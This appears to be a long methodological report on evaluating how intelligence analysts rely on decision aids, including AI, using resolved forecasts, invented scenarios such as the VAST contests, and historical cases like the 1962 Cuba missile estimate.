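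Doctors sometimes use a weaker test when patients don't receive the definitive one. In a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 received the definitive X-ray examination. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of any sign of an embolism during follow-up. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better check for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. An evaluator takes a similar shortcut by concluding from a lack of news that a suspected weapons programme does not exist.

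### Two hundred judgments

Suppose that analysts and an aid first disagree on 200 yes/no judgments, of which 120 later resolve.

| | Resolved, aid wrong | Resolved, aid right | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst follows the aid | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Analyst rejects the advice | 18 | 42 | 20 |
| Total | 24 | 96 | 80 |

Analysts followed 6 of the 24 pieces of advice now known to be wrong, so measured overreliance is 25%. Without further assumptions, true overreliance could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. It is lowest (6/44) if, in the unresolved cases, the aid was right every time analysts followed it and wrong every time they rejected it. It is highest (66/84) if the reverse is true.

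The evaluator can check one thing without any more answers. Analysts followed the aid in 50% of the resolved cases and 75% of the unresolved ones, a gap too large to put down to chance. The answers are therefore not missing completely at random, and there is no good reason to expect that 25% holds for all 200 cases. Other assumptions narrow the range:

| Assumption about the 80 unresolved cases | Overreliance in all 200 cases |
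|---|---|
| None | 14% to 79% |
| The aid was wrong no more often when analysts followed it than when they rejected it | 14% to 63% |
| The aid was wrong in 20% of cases, as in the resolved ones | 15% to 55% |
| Both of the above | 15% to 45% |
| Followed advice was wrong as often as in the resolved cases, and so was rejected advice | 33% |

The assumption in the second row is only that analysts are no worse than chance at telling good advice from bad. That seems reasonable here, since in the resolved cases 10% of the advice they followed was wrong, compared with 30% of the advice they rejected. The assumption might fail if an adversary had planted evidence that misled the aid and reassured the analysts.

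Assuming that the aid was wrong in 20% of the unresolved cases is riskier, because those cases may well be harder. If it was wrong in 40% of them, it gave wrong advice 32 times. Analysts rejected its advice in only 20 of the unresolved cases, so they must have followed wrong advice in at least 12. True overreliance would then lie between 32% and 68%, so the evaluator would know that 25% was too low.

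The last row applies the Begg and Greenes correction. It assumes that the aid was wrong in 10% of the 60 unresolved cases where analysts followed it and 30% of the 20 where they rejected it, which adds 6 wrong-advice cases to each group. Overreliance becomes 12/36, or 33%. RSR falls from 75% to 67% and RAIR rises from 56% to 66%, as expected when rejected advice resolves more often.

Weighting is another way to do the same calculation. Half of the followed advice resolved, so each of those resolved cases gets a weight of 2. Three quarters of the rejected advice resolved, so each of those resolved cases gets a weight of 4/3. The 6 instances of overreliance then count as 12, and the 18 correct rejections as 24.

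An evaluator can extend the method by weighting each topic or time horizon separately. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* does something similar for patients who have taken three screening tests. This makes the assumption easier to believe, because resolved and unresolved cases need to be alike only within each group. But each group must contain some resolved cases. If no explanation of a foreign leader's motives ever resolves, the evaluator has nothing to weight, and resolved judgments about elections can't represent those explanations.

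Corrections are also unreliable when they rest on small numbers, a problem that *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* describes. Here the false negatives are the 6 pieces of wrong advice that analysts followed. If there had been 3 by chance, the corrected overreliance would be 20%, and with 9 it would be 43%. An aid that is usually right will supply few such cases, however many judgments the agency records. The range in the first row of the table does not depend on a statistical model, so an evaluator should report it alongside any corrected figure. Resolving even a random sample of the missing cases would narrow that range more than a better formula would.

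### How much could the missing Canadian outcomes matter?

Mandel and Barnes checked whether leaving out some forecasts explained the Canadian unit's good results. About a fifth of the forecasts with numeric probabilities had ambiguous outcomes, which outside experts had labelled as partial occurrences, partial nonoccurrences or unknown. When they included these forecasts and coded the outcomes as 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5 respectively, the average Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.090. In a similar calculation that assigned a probability of 0.5 to forecasts using words such as "could", the score was 0.097. The researchers concluded that leaving out the forecasts did not explain the results.

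This conclusion is stronger than the check supports, because codes in the middle of the scale limit the possible penalty. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.81 if the event fails to happen, but only 0.16 against an outcome coded 0.5, where the worst possible score is 0.25. The published averages imply that the ambiguous forecasts averaged about 0.15, close to the 0.16 for a forecast of 0.9.

Middle codes can understate the penalty even when they are right on average. Suppose an event coded as unknown is equally likely to have happened or not. A forecast of 0.9 would score 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it did not, for an average of 0.41, but it scores only 0.16 against a code of 0.5. The difference is 0.25 whatever the forecast. If a code of 0.25 or 0.75 is also the probability that the event happened, the difference is about 0.19. Correcting for this would raise the overall score from 0.090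 to between 0.13 and 0.14, which is still good.

The correction is unnecessary if an event happened in part. Friedman and Zeckhauser also suggest coding an arguable outcome as a fraction, and if a government withdraws half of its troops, 0.5 may be the best description of what happened. The check by Mandel and Barnes is reasonable for such cases, but less so when an event either happened or did not and the experts could not confirm which.

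A much harsher assumption gives an idea of how far the result could move. If the ambiguous fifth had all been forecasts of 0.9 for events that failed to happen, the average would be:

0.8 × 0.074 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.22

That is almost as bad as the 0.24 that someone would have scored by giving every resolved event the same probability. It is also very unlikely, since the same analysts were on the correct side of 0.5 in 94% of the forecasts with clear outcomes. They probably also forecast the ambiguous questions well, but the evidence for that is their record on the clear ones, and the middle codes add little to it.

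For forecasts that used "could" or "might", a probability of 0.5 is easier to defend because these words commit the analyst to very little. The resulting score of 0.25 is harsh on an analyst who knew more than the wording conveyed and lenient on one who was confident but wrong. Neither calculation covers the conditional forecasts and explanations, which make up most of the unscored judgments.

Evaluators can't use the same method to check a measure of reliance. A code of 0.5 barely changes the Brier score, but using it here means assuming that the aid does no better than a coin toss in the unresolved cases. In the 200 judgments, the aid would count as half wrong in each of those cases, which would add 30 instances of following wrong advice and 10 of rejecting it. Overreliance would rise from 25% to 36/64, or 56%.

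### Were the scored questions too easy?

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the Canadian results but doubted the comparison with Tetlock's earlier study of political experts. Those experts forecast anonymously, often five or more years ahead, whereas the Canadian analysts were accountable for their forecasts, 59% of which covered less than six months and 96% less than a year. Tetlock and Mellers had led the winning team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Over similar time frames, their best groups of forecasters had Brier scores similar to the Canadians'.

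They also object that nobody has standardised the difficulty of the questions. Predicting the weather is easier in Phoenix, where it rarely changes, than in St. Louis. Friedman and Zeckhauser make the same point with games of chance. The best possible forecaster would average 0.25 when predicting coin tosses, but about 0.07 when predicting whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which could mean that the analysts were excellent or that many of the questions were easy.

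Experts classified 55% of the Canadian forecasts as harder, but they did so after the events, when a question may look easier than it was. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. If no clash occurs, a rater may call the question easy, though one nervous junior officer could have changed the answer. An analyst who followed an aid's warning of a clash would count as overreliant, even if the two sides had come very close to fighting.

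Some mistakes do more harm than others, but the Brier score penalises a missed war no more than an equally confident false alarm, and RAIR and RSR also count every case equally. Tetlock and Mellers remark that analysts whose only mistake was to miss World War III shouldn't expect public praise. Such events are so rare that a set of resolved judgments may not contain any, so an agency would learn little about the cases it fears most from good reliance in that set.

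Tetlock and Mellers call for studies of many more forecasters, organisations, questions and time frames, but admit that researchers don't yet know how to define the populations they should sample from. Weighting has the same problem, because an agency can weight its scored cases to match the judgments it made last year, but not the questions it will face in the next crisis, which it can't list in advance.

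In Policy Options, Mandel was sceptical both of people who would declare victory for the intelligence agencies and of people who tried to explain the good results away. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, then tested whether easy topics explained the good results. They collected 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used terms such as "likely" that they could translate into numbers. These forecasts again showed very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence.

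The forecasts that the reports presented as key judgments were just as good as the rest. This counts against the idea that analysts had padded their reports with minor and obvious predictions that inflated the results. In that case the key judgments should have been worse, although an important question can also be easy.

Mandel and Barnes also compared forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% with less certain ones, reasoning that analysts are most certain about easy questions. Discrimination was worse for the nearly certain forecasts, and calibration was no different. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the analysts were underconfident. An underconfident analyst might assign 90% to an easy question, putting it in the less certain group.

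The other 1,609 forecasts, or 44%, were too imprecise to translate into probabilities. Mandel and Barnes calculated that even if each had been assigned a probability of 0.5, the full set would still have scored far better than guessing strategies. Assigning 0.5 again fixes the penalty at 0.25 per forecast when the outcome is clear. If the other 2,013 forecasts had an average penalty of 0.074, as in the earlier study, the overall average would be 0.15. That would still indicate real skill, but it is twice the penalty for the forecasts with usable probabilities.

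Even for the 2,013 good forecasts, measured accuracy depends on how the researchers translated the probability terms. Mandel and Irwin found that accuracy drops substantially if readers of the reports interpret those terms themselves. An aid that gives its estimates in words has the same problem, because the analyst and the evaluator may disagree about what an estimate meant. Mandel and Barnes recommend that analysts avoid imprecise language, which would make more forecasts scorable without any new information about what happened.

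## Can invented scenarios with built-in answers show how analysts rely on aids?

An evaluator who invents a scenario sets the correct answer and chooses when the aid is wrong, so every judgment can be scored. In principle, the evaluator can then measure exactly how often analysts follow bad advice and reject good advice. It is harder to know how far those results hold in real analytic work, which is a question of external validity. The best-known scenarios also have a more basic limitation, because their designers built them to test software or reasoning and did not record how people responded to advice.

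### How to build a scenario

Designers write the hidden story first, because the rest of the test material is based on it. *Creating realistic, scenario-based synthetic data for test and evaluation* (Whiting, Haack and Varley, 2008) describes how a team at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States did this to test analysis software. The team wrote a scenario with an invented threat, turned the threat into pieces of data, and embedded these in a larger set of other data.

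Suppose the hidden story is that a country is moving troops to its border for an exercise and has no plan to attack. The designer works out what traces this would leave, such as satellite images of field hospitals, an intercepted order cancelling leave, and a newspaper complaint about blocked roads. The designer then adds many unrelated reports and damages some of the relevant ones by removing dates or misspelling names. If the scenario includes deception, the designer also writes reports that the adversary would want analysts to believe. The material should give analysts some reason to consider deception, because otherwise they lose marks only for failing to guess.

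The designer also fixes the aid's advice for each case, so that every participant gets the same advice, and asks participants for a first judgment before showing it to them. The designer then runs a pilot to find out how difficult the cases are. Suppose there are 40 yes/no cases, the aid is right in half of them, and its mistakes are unrelated to the analysts' own. If pilot participants are right 70% of the time on their own, an average analyst will provide 6 cases for RAIR and 14 for RSR. If they are right 95% of the time, only one case is left for RAIR, a shortage similar to that in the records of the accurate Canadian unit. Designers can make invented cases harder, which they can't do with real ones.

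### The story's answer and the evidence's answer

A scenario can have two kinds of built-in answer. One is what happens in the author's story. The other is the probability calculated from the stated evidence using Bayes' rule, which combines how likely something was beforehand with how well it explains the evidence.

Suppose the briefing tells analysts that one in four troop build-ups of this kind has ended in an attack. Field hospitals appear in 70% of build-ups that precede an attack and 20% of the others. For cancelled leave the figures are 60% and 30%, and the two signs occur independently of each other within each group. The analysts see both signs:

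Attack: 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.105

No attack: 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.045

Probability of attack = 0.105 / (0.105 + 0.045) = 0.70

In an invented scenario, the aid advises "attack likely", and an analyst who first thought an attack unlikely has to decide whether to switch. The scenario ends with the troops going home.

| Standard | Right answer | Analyst switches to "attack likely" | Analyst keeps "attack unlikely" |
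|---|---|---|---|
| The author's story | No attack | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |
| The stated evidence | 70% chance of attack | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |

The two standards conflict just as much when applied to probabilities. If the analyst moves from 40% to 70%, the Brier score against the story worsens from 0.16 to 0.49, even though 70% is the probability that the evidence supports.

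These results can't be reconciled with one scenario, but they can be with many, provided that the endings occur as often as the evidence implies. If the troops attack in seven out of ten scenarios with these two signs, an analyst who always follows the aid is right seven times. But scenario writers may like surprise endings. If the troops attack in only three of the ten, an analyst who follows the aid's sound advice is marked wrong seven times.

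Designers can prevent this by drawing the endings at random. They first randomly choose whether the story contains an attack, with a probability of 25%, and then which signs appear, using the stated percentages. Over many scenarios, 70% of those with both signs will contain an attack. The evaluator can then use the story's answers to check overall accuracy and the evidence's answers to judge each decision to follow the aid.

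The problem also disappears if the evidence leaves only one reasonable explanation, as in a well-made detective story. Such scenarios are easier to score, but they leave out the uncertainty that makes many intelligence judgments difficult.

### Hidden plots in the VAST contests

The best-known scenarios of the detective kind come from the contests in Visual Analytics Science and Technology (VAST), which test software that helps people explore data. According to *The VAST Challenge*, the organisers invented the data because researchers generally have no access to analysts or to the operational data they use. In the first contest, which Grinstein, O'Connell and colleagues describe in *VAST 2006 Contest*, participants had to find possible political wrongdoing in the fictitious town of Alderwood. The series continues, and IEEE VIS's *VAST Challenge* (2025) lists a session at its visualisation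 conference in November 2025.

In the second contest, participants received 1,500 invented news stories, two blog excerpts, ten pictures, three small databases and some reference material. Plaisant, Grinstein and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating Visual Analytics at the 2007 VAST Symposium Contest*, explain that the designers spread several plots across these documents and left gaps in the information. Participants had about four months to identify the people, places and events involved, and needed no outside knowledge.

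The organisers scored seven entries against the hidden plots. The formula for people was:

Score = plot members found + bystanders identified as such − ½ × (people wrongly accused + plot members missed) + ¼ × (correct pairs of person and organisation)

A team that found eight of ten plotters and accused two innocent people would get 8 − ½ × (2 + 2) = 6 points, plus any credit for bystanders and pairs. The formula for events deducted points for missed events but not for false ones, so a team would have lost no points by accepting a false event that an aid had suggested.

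Both winning entries scored above 85% on these questions. That figure does not show how much the software contributed, and a third team achieved the best accuracy with off-the-shelf tools and extensive manual work. The figure also does not measure reliance, because nobody recorded what contestants thought before they used the software.

One winner's account nevertheless contains a good example of reliance on a faulty aid. The Georgia Tech team's program drew connections using lists of names that software had already extracted from the documents. After a few hours without definite leads, the team went back to reading the stories, realised that the program was missing connections, and found that the lists had left out many mentions of important people and organisations. Correcting this added more than 6,000 links between names and documents. The contest scored only the final answer, so it did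 not measure the team's early reliance on the incomplete lists or its later correction.

An evaluator could study reliance using the VAST data sets in the SEMVAST Project, an online repository that supplies solutions for most of them. The evaluator would still need to collect a first judgment on each question and provide advice known to be right or wrong.

### An invented terrorist plot with 441 reports

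Labib, Chakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems*, came closer to testing a decision aid in an intelligence setting. Their scenario, about preparations for a far-right terrorist attack in a Western European city, contained 441 short reports of radio messages intercepted over five days. Most of the messages came from military police and civilians. Former British intelligence analysts supported the team that wrote the scenario. To imitate real reports, the team deleted some details and misspelled some names.

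Forty-five lay volunteers played the analysts, in groups of seven or eight, and rated the threat in reports on a scale from 1 to 5. One group worked without the aid. In the others, the aid learned from each volunteer's ratings and rated the remaining reports. Some of these groups also saw a combined rating from the whole team. Volunteers with the aid rated about 18% to 22% of the reports themselves, compared with 65% in the group without it.

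The researchers calculated the correct ratings from information supplied by the senior intelligence expert who designed the scenario. They counted a rating as accurate if it was on the same side of the line between 3 and 4 as the correct rating. Accuracy was 72% without the aid and between 83% and 92% with it. Most of the reports were probably harmless, though, so someone who rated every report low-risk might also have done fairly well on this measure.

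The results for teams were less favourable than Labib and colleagues suggest. They report that the aid reduced team bias, which they measured by how closely members' ratings agreed with one another and with the right ratings. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement. The group without the aid scored 0.795, higher than four of the five groups that used it.

The higher accuracy with the aid also does not show that volunteers relied on it appropriately. The aid rated most reports automatically, so a volunteer could have benefited without weighing any of its advice. Because the aid learned from that same volunteer, it may also have repeated the volunteer's mistakes. The researchers already had the right answers, so they could have measured RAIR and RSR by asking volunteers to rate a sample of reports before and after seeing the aid's rating.

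### Tasks that reveal how analysts reason

Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, designed two tasks in which a person's answers together identify how they used the evidence. Each task had two hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence, with labels showing whether each piece was consistent with each hypothesis. In the first task, people who count only supporting evidence choose hypothesis A, while those who consider contrary evidence choose B. In the second, people who count only contrary evidence choose A and everyone else chooses B.

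The participants were 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets on their first day of a training course. About 66% balanced supporting and contrary evidence, 19% counted only supporting evidence, and 15% counted only contrary evidence. In another pair of tasks, the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, and 83% of the participants changed their answer accordingly.

These answers don't establish what happened in a story, and the study included no AI aid, but an evaluator could add one. In the first task, A is the answer reached by ignoring contrary evidence. If an analyst first chose B and then switched to A because the aid recommended it, the evaluator would count this as overreliance, judged by the evidence. This requires agreement that balancing the evidence is the right approach. But analysts using the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a widely taught technique that the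 study set out to question, rank hypotheses by the evidence against them.

The study also gives a reason not to use volunteers in place of analysts. In a separate experiment with 161 university staff and students, 62% of those who saw the same table layout as the Dutch participants chose A in the first task, compared with 19% of the Dutch participants. The two groups differed in age, sex and much else, so military experience may not explain the gap. Still, an aid that improved the university group's reasoning might have helped the analysts little.

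An earlier trial, which Dhami and colleagues summarise, used the other kind of built-in answer, a correct probability for each hypothesis. Fifty analysts judged the probabilities of four hypotheses from 12 pieces of evidence, and the researchers measured how far their judgments were from the correct values. Analysts trained in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses were no more accurate than the others. The same scoring would work for software, because it shows whether advice moves an analyst toward the probability the evidence supports.

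It is hard to find experiments from 2025 and 2026 that give analysts an AI aid in an invented intelligence scenario, although agencies may have run some without publishing them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested people's reliance on a language model, but using general questions. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) used invented data with known answers, but tested language models without human analysts.

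### Would analysts behave the same way at work?

Evidence in a scenario is usually cleaner than real reporting. The Dutch participants did not have to decide whether a report supported a hypothesis, because labels already showed this. The layout of the evidence can also change the results. When the university volunteers saw the hypotheses in rows instead of columns, the share choosing A fell from 62% to 39%. If an aid's display also rearranges the evidence, the new layout, rather than the advice, might explain a change in judgment.

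Designers add gaps, errors and contradictions to make invented scenarios more realistic, and VAST contestants noticed inconsistencies like those in real data. But misspelled names make reports harder to read, whereas real analysts often struggle to work out what a report means. A more realistic method is to plant invented events in genuine, anonymised material, as some computer security researchers do with network traffic. An agency could do this with old reports if it was sure they didn't already contain a real plot.

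The author's beliefs about how the world works also become part of the answer. In the troop build-up example, the author assumed that the two signs were independent. But an army that sets up field hospitals may always cancel leave for its medical staff. The second sign would then add nothing, and the probability of an attack would be 54%. An analyst who noticed this and moved from 40% to 54% would seem to have given too little weight to an aid that advised 70%.

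Labib and colleagues faced a related risk, because the team that built the aid also calculated the right ratings. The aid assumed that a report at least as risky as another on every attribute should get at least as high a rating. If the scenario's designer made the same assumption, the aid's accuracy partly reflects that overlap.

Blind review can reveal such problems. Practitioners read the reports without seeing the ending or the intended probability and give their own answers. The designer then revises any case in which they reach a different conclusion for good reasons. Having former analysts help write the scenario, as Labib and colleagues did, is not a substitute for blind review. However, designers who keep only the cases on which practitioners agree lose the ambiguous ones, and reviewers from one agency may share the same mistaken assumptions.

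Participants may also behave differently because they expect a trick. VAST contestants knew that the data contained plots, whereas an analyst at work may follow a suspicious pattern that leads nowhere. The 2007 contestants could practise on the previous year's task and solution, and the organisers found that analyses had improved a lot. The contestants may have become better analysts, or they may have learned how contest designers hide plots.

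People who suspect that the aid will mislead them probably check it more carefully, so the test underestimates overreliance. The instructions for Theta warned participants that its answers might be wrong even when they sounded convincing. This warning is realistic if the agency gives its analysts the same one, but otherwise it makes participants more careful than they would be at work. Designers can reduce suspicion by including scenarios without a plot and long runs of good advice, or by making the aid one of several tools in a routine training exercise so that it does not look like the subject of the test.

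A related problem is that test aids tend to be wrong far more often than an agency would tolerate. Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, chose hotel reviews on which their aid was right exactly half the time, which provides enough cases of both right and wrong advice. If the aid were right 90% of the time, the 40 cases described above would yield fewer than three for RSR instead of 14, and the designer would need 200 cases to get 14.

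Evaluators can adjust the results for a more realistic error rate. Suppose RAIR is 0.6 and RSR is 0.8 in a test where the aid is right in half of the disagreements. The analyst ends up right in 70% of them. If the aid is right in 90% of disagreements in real work, the same ratios give 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 62%. But the ratios may change, since analysts who see the aid fail more often will probably trust it less. Experiments that vary the aid's accuracy can test this.

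A scenario also lacks the consequences of real work. Time pressure is fairly easy to reproduce, and the volunteers without an aid in the study by Labib and colleagues did not finish their 441 reports. The risk of blame is harder to reproduce. At work, an analyst might follow an aid to avoid blame for overruling it if it turns out to be right, or reject it because the analyst will have to defend the report. It is therefore unclear whether a test without consequences makes reliance look too high or too low. Designers can ask participants to sign their judgments and defend them before a supervisor. The VAST contests offered awards and publication, which give participants good reasons to try hard but do not reproduce the fear of missing an attack.

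Language models make scenarios easier to write. Microsoft's *Accelerating detection engineering using AI assisted synthetic attack logs generation* (2026) proposes using them to produce artificial records of cyberattacks, to complement staging real attacks in a laboratory, which is slow and laborious. An evaluator could produce fictional intelligence reports in a similar way. But if the same model serves as the aid, it may interpret its own writing more easily than a real report, so the evaluator should have a different model or people write the reports.

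A language model used as the aid may also respond differently to scenarios that look fictional. Its training data contain many stories and exam questions, so a report about a made-up country might lead it to predict a dramatic ending or to answer more boldly than it would about a real crisis. Analysts in the study would then see different advice from what the model gives them at work. Recording the model's answers in advance ensures that every analyst sees the same advice, but that advice could still be atypical. Using real countries doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may rely on its training data about them instead of the invented reports.

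Evaluators can at least test for this before any analyst takes part. *Intelligence Without Integrity* checks whether models reach the right conclusion from invented data and then maintain it under pressure. An evaluator could hold the evidence constant in the same way and change only the signs of fiction, for example by presenting one version as a classroom exercise and another in the format of the agency's own reports. If the model's advice differs between the versions, the scenario is unsuitable for measuring reliance on that model. Even if the advice matches, the model may have recognised both versions as invented, so the evaluator should also compare the model's error rate on the scenario with its record on real cases.

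## Can past intelligence cases with known outcomes serve as tests?

Past cases avoid some weaknesses of invented scenarios because the reporting and the outcome are real. An evaluator gives today's analysts a question that analysts once faced, the reports available at the time, and an aid's advice, then scores their answers against what happened. It is hard to keep the outcome out of the test, because participants may remember it, a language model's training data may include it, and the evaluator knows it while choosing the evidence.

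### Turning the 1962 Cuba estimate into a test

The American estimate of 19 September 1962 is a convenient example because declassified records show what officials knew almost day by day. Its conclusions appear in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). The agencies judged that the Soviet build-up was mainly meant to protect the Cuban government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They saw that ballistic missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but thought that placing them there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date".

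The evaluator starts by writing a question with a clear answer, such as whether the Soviet Union would have medium-range ballistic missiles in Cuba by the end of October 1962. The answer is yes, since documents in the CIA's *The Aftermath* show that reconnaissance had spotted 33 of them by 29 October. The question needs a date because the answer was changing in September. *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), an internal review from that November, concludes that there were probably no ballistic missiles in Cuba when an American plane photographed the island on 5 September. Two weeks later an observer saw surface-to-surface missiles coming off a ship. Adding "or intermediate-range" to the question, as the estimate did, would make it harder to score, because launch sites for those missiles were under construction but the CIA had no evidence that any of the missiles had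 arrived.

Next, the evaluator sets a cut-off date, here 19 September, and collects the information that had reached the analysts by then. The file excludes the report of missiles sighted at the port on 19 September because the CIA did not distribute it until 2 October.

| Information | When analysts had it | In the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier flights had disproved recurring reports of missile bases in Cuba | July | Yes |
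| Photographs showed at least seven anti-aircraft missile sites in western Cuba | End of August | Yes |
| A site at Banes might hold another kind of missile | 6 September | Yes |
| The Banes missiles were short-range weapons for coastal defence | 14 September | Yes |
| An observer saw surface-to-surface missiles at the port of Mariel | 2 October | No |
| The August photographs also contained vehicles and building material at a future ballistic missile site | On re-examination | No |

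Moving the cut-off date slightly can change the case. A file cut off on 10 September would have contained the suspicion about Banes but not the explanation, so an analyst would have had more reason to worry.

The evaluator must also choose a manageable number of documents. In April, American intelligence had intercepted a personal message to a Russian in Cuba who had once been at a missile test range. Lehman reports that nobody considered the message solid enough to publish on its own. It was easy to discount among the mass of agent and refugee reports, but in a file of 30 documents it would look like the key to the case. The file therefore also needs many false and irrelevant reports.

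Then the evaluator removes names and places. This is difficult for the Cuban missile case, because the judgment depended on whether a superpower was willing to put missiles on an island close to its rival, and removing those facts would remove the evidence.

The advice comes last, and one version could draw on a cable in which John McCone, the CIA's director, argued against the estimate. He wrote that a base in Cuba would give the Soviets a strong bargaining position elsewhere, so they might take an unexpected risk to get one. The State Department published the cable as *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*. (The title seems to confuse sender and recipient, since the text comments on conclusions that Washington had cabled to McCone while he was on leave.) An evaluator could present McCone's argument as an aid's recommendation of "missiles likely", present the agencies' own reasoning as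 "missiles unlikely", and give each version to half of the participants. Those who first think missiles unlikely and then see McCone's argument count towards RAIR, while those who first think them likely and then see the agencies' reasoning count towards RSR.

When McCone raised the possibility of missiles in August 1962, according to Lehman, there was no evidence that anyone was installing them. A decision aid, such as a statistical model based on past Soviet behaviour, would probably have given the same answer as the agencies. The advice that proved true may therefore not have been warranted by the evidence at the time.

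### Participants who know the ending

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, gives a good rule for choosing past events. People should know enough about the event to reason about it sensibly, but not know how it turned out. People already know what happened in Cuba, so that case works better as an illustration than as a test.

Recognition mainly inflates RSR. Suppose 100 participants receive the wrong advice, "missiles unlikely". If nobody recognises the case, 20 of them first think missiles likely and 12 of those keep their answer, for an RSR of 0.6. Now suppose 10 of the other 80 recognise the case as Cuba. They answer correctly from the start and ignore the advice, so RSR rises to 22/30, or 0.73, though nobody has become better at spotting bad advice. If the advice had been right, those 10 would have agreed with it from the start, so RAIR would not have counted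 them.

The evaluator can ask participants afterwards whether they recognised the case and exclude those who did. This misses anyone who only vaguely remembers the outcome, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that a little knowledge is enough to shift a judgment. He gave students in Israel short descriptions of obscure events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the description, while others also read a sentence reporting one of the four outcomes as the true one, whether or not it was.

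Students who had not heard an outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory on average, while those who heard that the British had won gave 57.2%. Hearing an outcome raised the probability students gave it in all 24 such comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In another experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points higher.

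FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an atlas of replication studies, lists one successful replication of the 1975 paper and two failures. The successful one had 890 participants and repeated the experiment closest to an evaluator's problem, in which people had to ignore the outcome. But a preregistered study from 2025 failed to replicate the original finding and concluded that its replicability was low. The size of the effect is uncertain, so an evaluator can't reliably correct scores by subtracting ten points.

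Hindsight may do more damage through the evaluator's choice of material than through the participants. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts Fischhoff's students thought mattered. Those who heard that the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution from early defeats. Lehman does the same when he remarks that, in retrospect, the anti-aircraft sites in Cuba surrounded the areas intended for ballistic missiles. An evaluator who has read this may include a map of the sites and leave out a dozen reports that led nowhere. The participants would then find the right answer more easily than the analysts of 1962 could have, and advice against it would look foolish. A fixed rule for choosing material helps, such as including every report on Cuba that reached a particular office in the two weeks before the cut-off.

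### Famous failures and forgotten successes

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Misjudged Cuba Buildup, Memos Say* (1992) reported that the CIA released 112 secret documents about Cuba at a seminar thirty years after the Cuban missile crisis. An estimate that came true would attract less interest, so the best-known cases are likely to be failures. A test built from them is unfair to analysts who reject an aid's advice.

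Suppose 15 of the 20 cases in a test are failures, and the aid always contradicts the original analysts. The aid would be right in 75% of the cases without using any evidence about them. In the Canadian unit described earlier, where 94% of the scored forecasts were on the correct side of 0.5, the same aid would have been right about 6% of the time. Participants who reason like the original analysts will also start out wrong in most of the cases, which leaves 15 cases for measuring RAIR and only five for measuring RSR. They may eventually notice that the obvious answer is usually wrong and start following the aid for that reason.

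*How Good Is Your Batting Average* (Marchio, 2016) describes a better source of cases. Between 1955 and 1962, American agencies produced about 150 "validity studies" of more than 200 national estimates. When an estimate came up for revision, the agencies that had contributed to it criticised the old version, and the Board of National Estimates combined their comments. The studies generally found a judgment to be valid, flawed, or not yet possible to assess. Most studies concluded that the main judgments had held up.

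Many of these estimates concern events that few analysts today would recognise with the names removed. In 1956 the agencies judged a settlement in Algeria within 12 months slightly more likely than not, which proved wrong. That year they also correctly expected Franco to stay in power in Spain. A test that mixed such cases in realistic proportions would have fewer dramatic outcomes, but it would need far more cases to include enough errors to measure RAIR.

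The studies are less useful as a source of known answers. The agencies evaluated their own work, Marchio found no common criteria, and a verdict such as "substantially correct" does not show whether any particular judgment was right. Sherman Kent, who led the effort with Abbot Smith, later wrote that his office was dismayed at its failure to do a more convincing job and much relieved when the studies gradually ended. An evaluator would have to return to each estimate and determine the answers again.

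Some outcomes would still be missing. In the 1970s, officials kept a running score of political forecasts for one year and found the exercise futile because half of the events never resolved. Many of the others happened "but not quite in the way described in the estimates". In other cases, American policy changed the outcome. The agencies had expected Brazil to move to the left in 1955, and reviewers thought American economic aid was part of the reason it had not.

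Surprises that the analysts never considered are also hard to test fairly. In 1958 Smith reviewed the estimates on the Soviet Union and listed the three errors he considered truly serious. Each was a failure to foresee something, such as the 1956 upheavals in Eastern Europe, which the agencies had not even hinted were possible. If an evaluator asks participants whether there will be an uprising in Eastern Europe this year, the question gives them the idea that the original analysts lacked. Also asking about several uprisings that never happened makes the hint less obvious.

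### Missing papers and revised answers

Released files usually contain less irrelevant material than the ones analysts worked with. In the foreword to its collection on the missile crisis, the CIA (1992) explained that it had shortened some documents to save space and cut irrelevant material from others to speed up declassification. That may be sensible for a historian of the crisis, but the irrelevant material may have been what made the missiles hard to foresee.

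Officials also disagreed about what the September 1962 file contained. A CIA paper stated there had been no valid reports of an offensive build-up while the agencies were discussing the estimate, and McCone queried this in the margin. According to a memorandum in the CIA's collection, he had told the president's advisers on 31 October that the estimate failed to fully appraise the available reports. If McCone was right, an evaluator who includes only the reports the agencies took seriously at the time leaves out evidence they should have used. The participants would then have better grounds for rejecting the "missiles likely" advice than the original analysts had.

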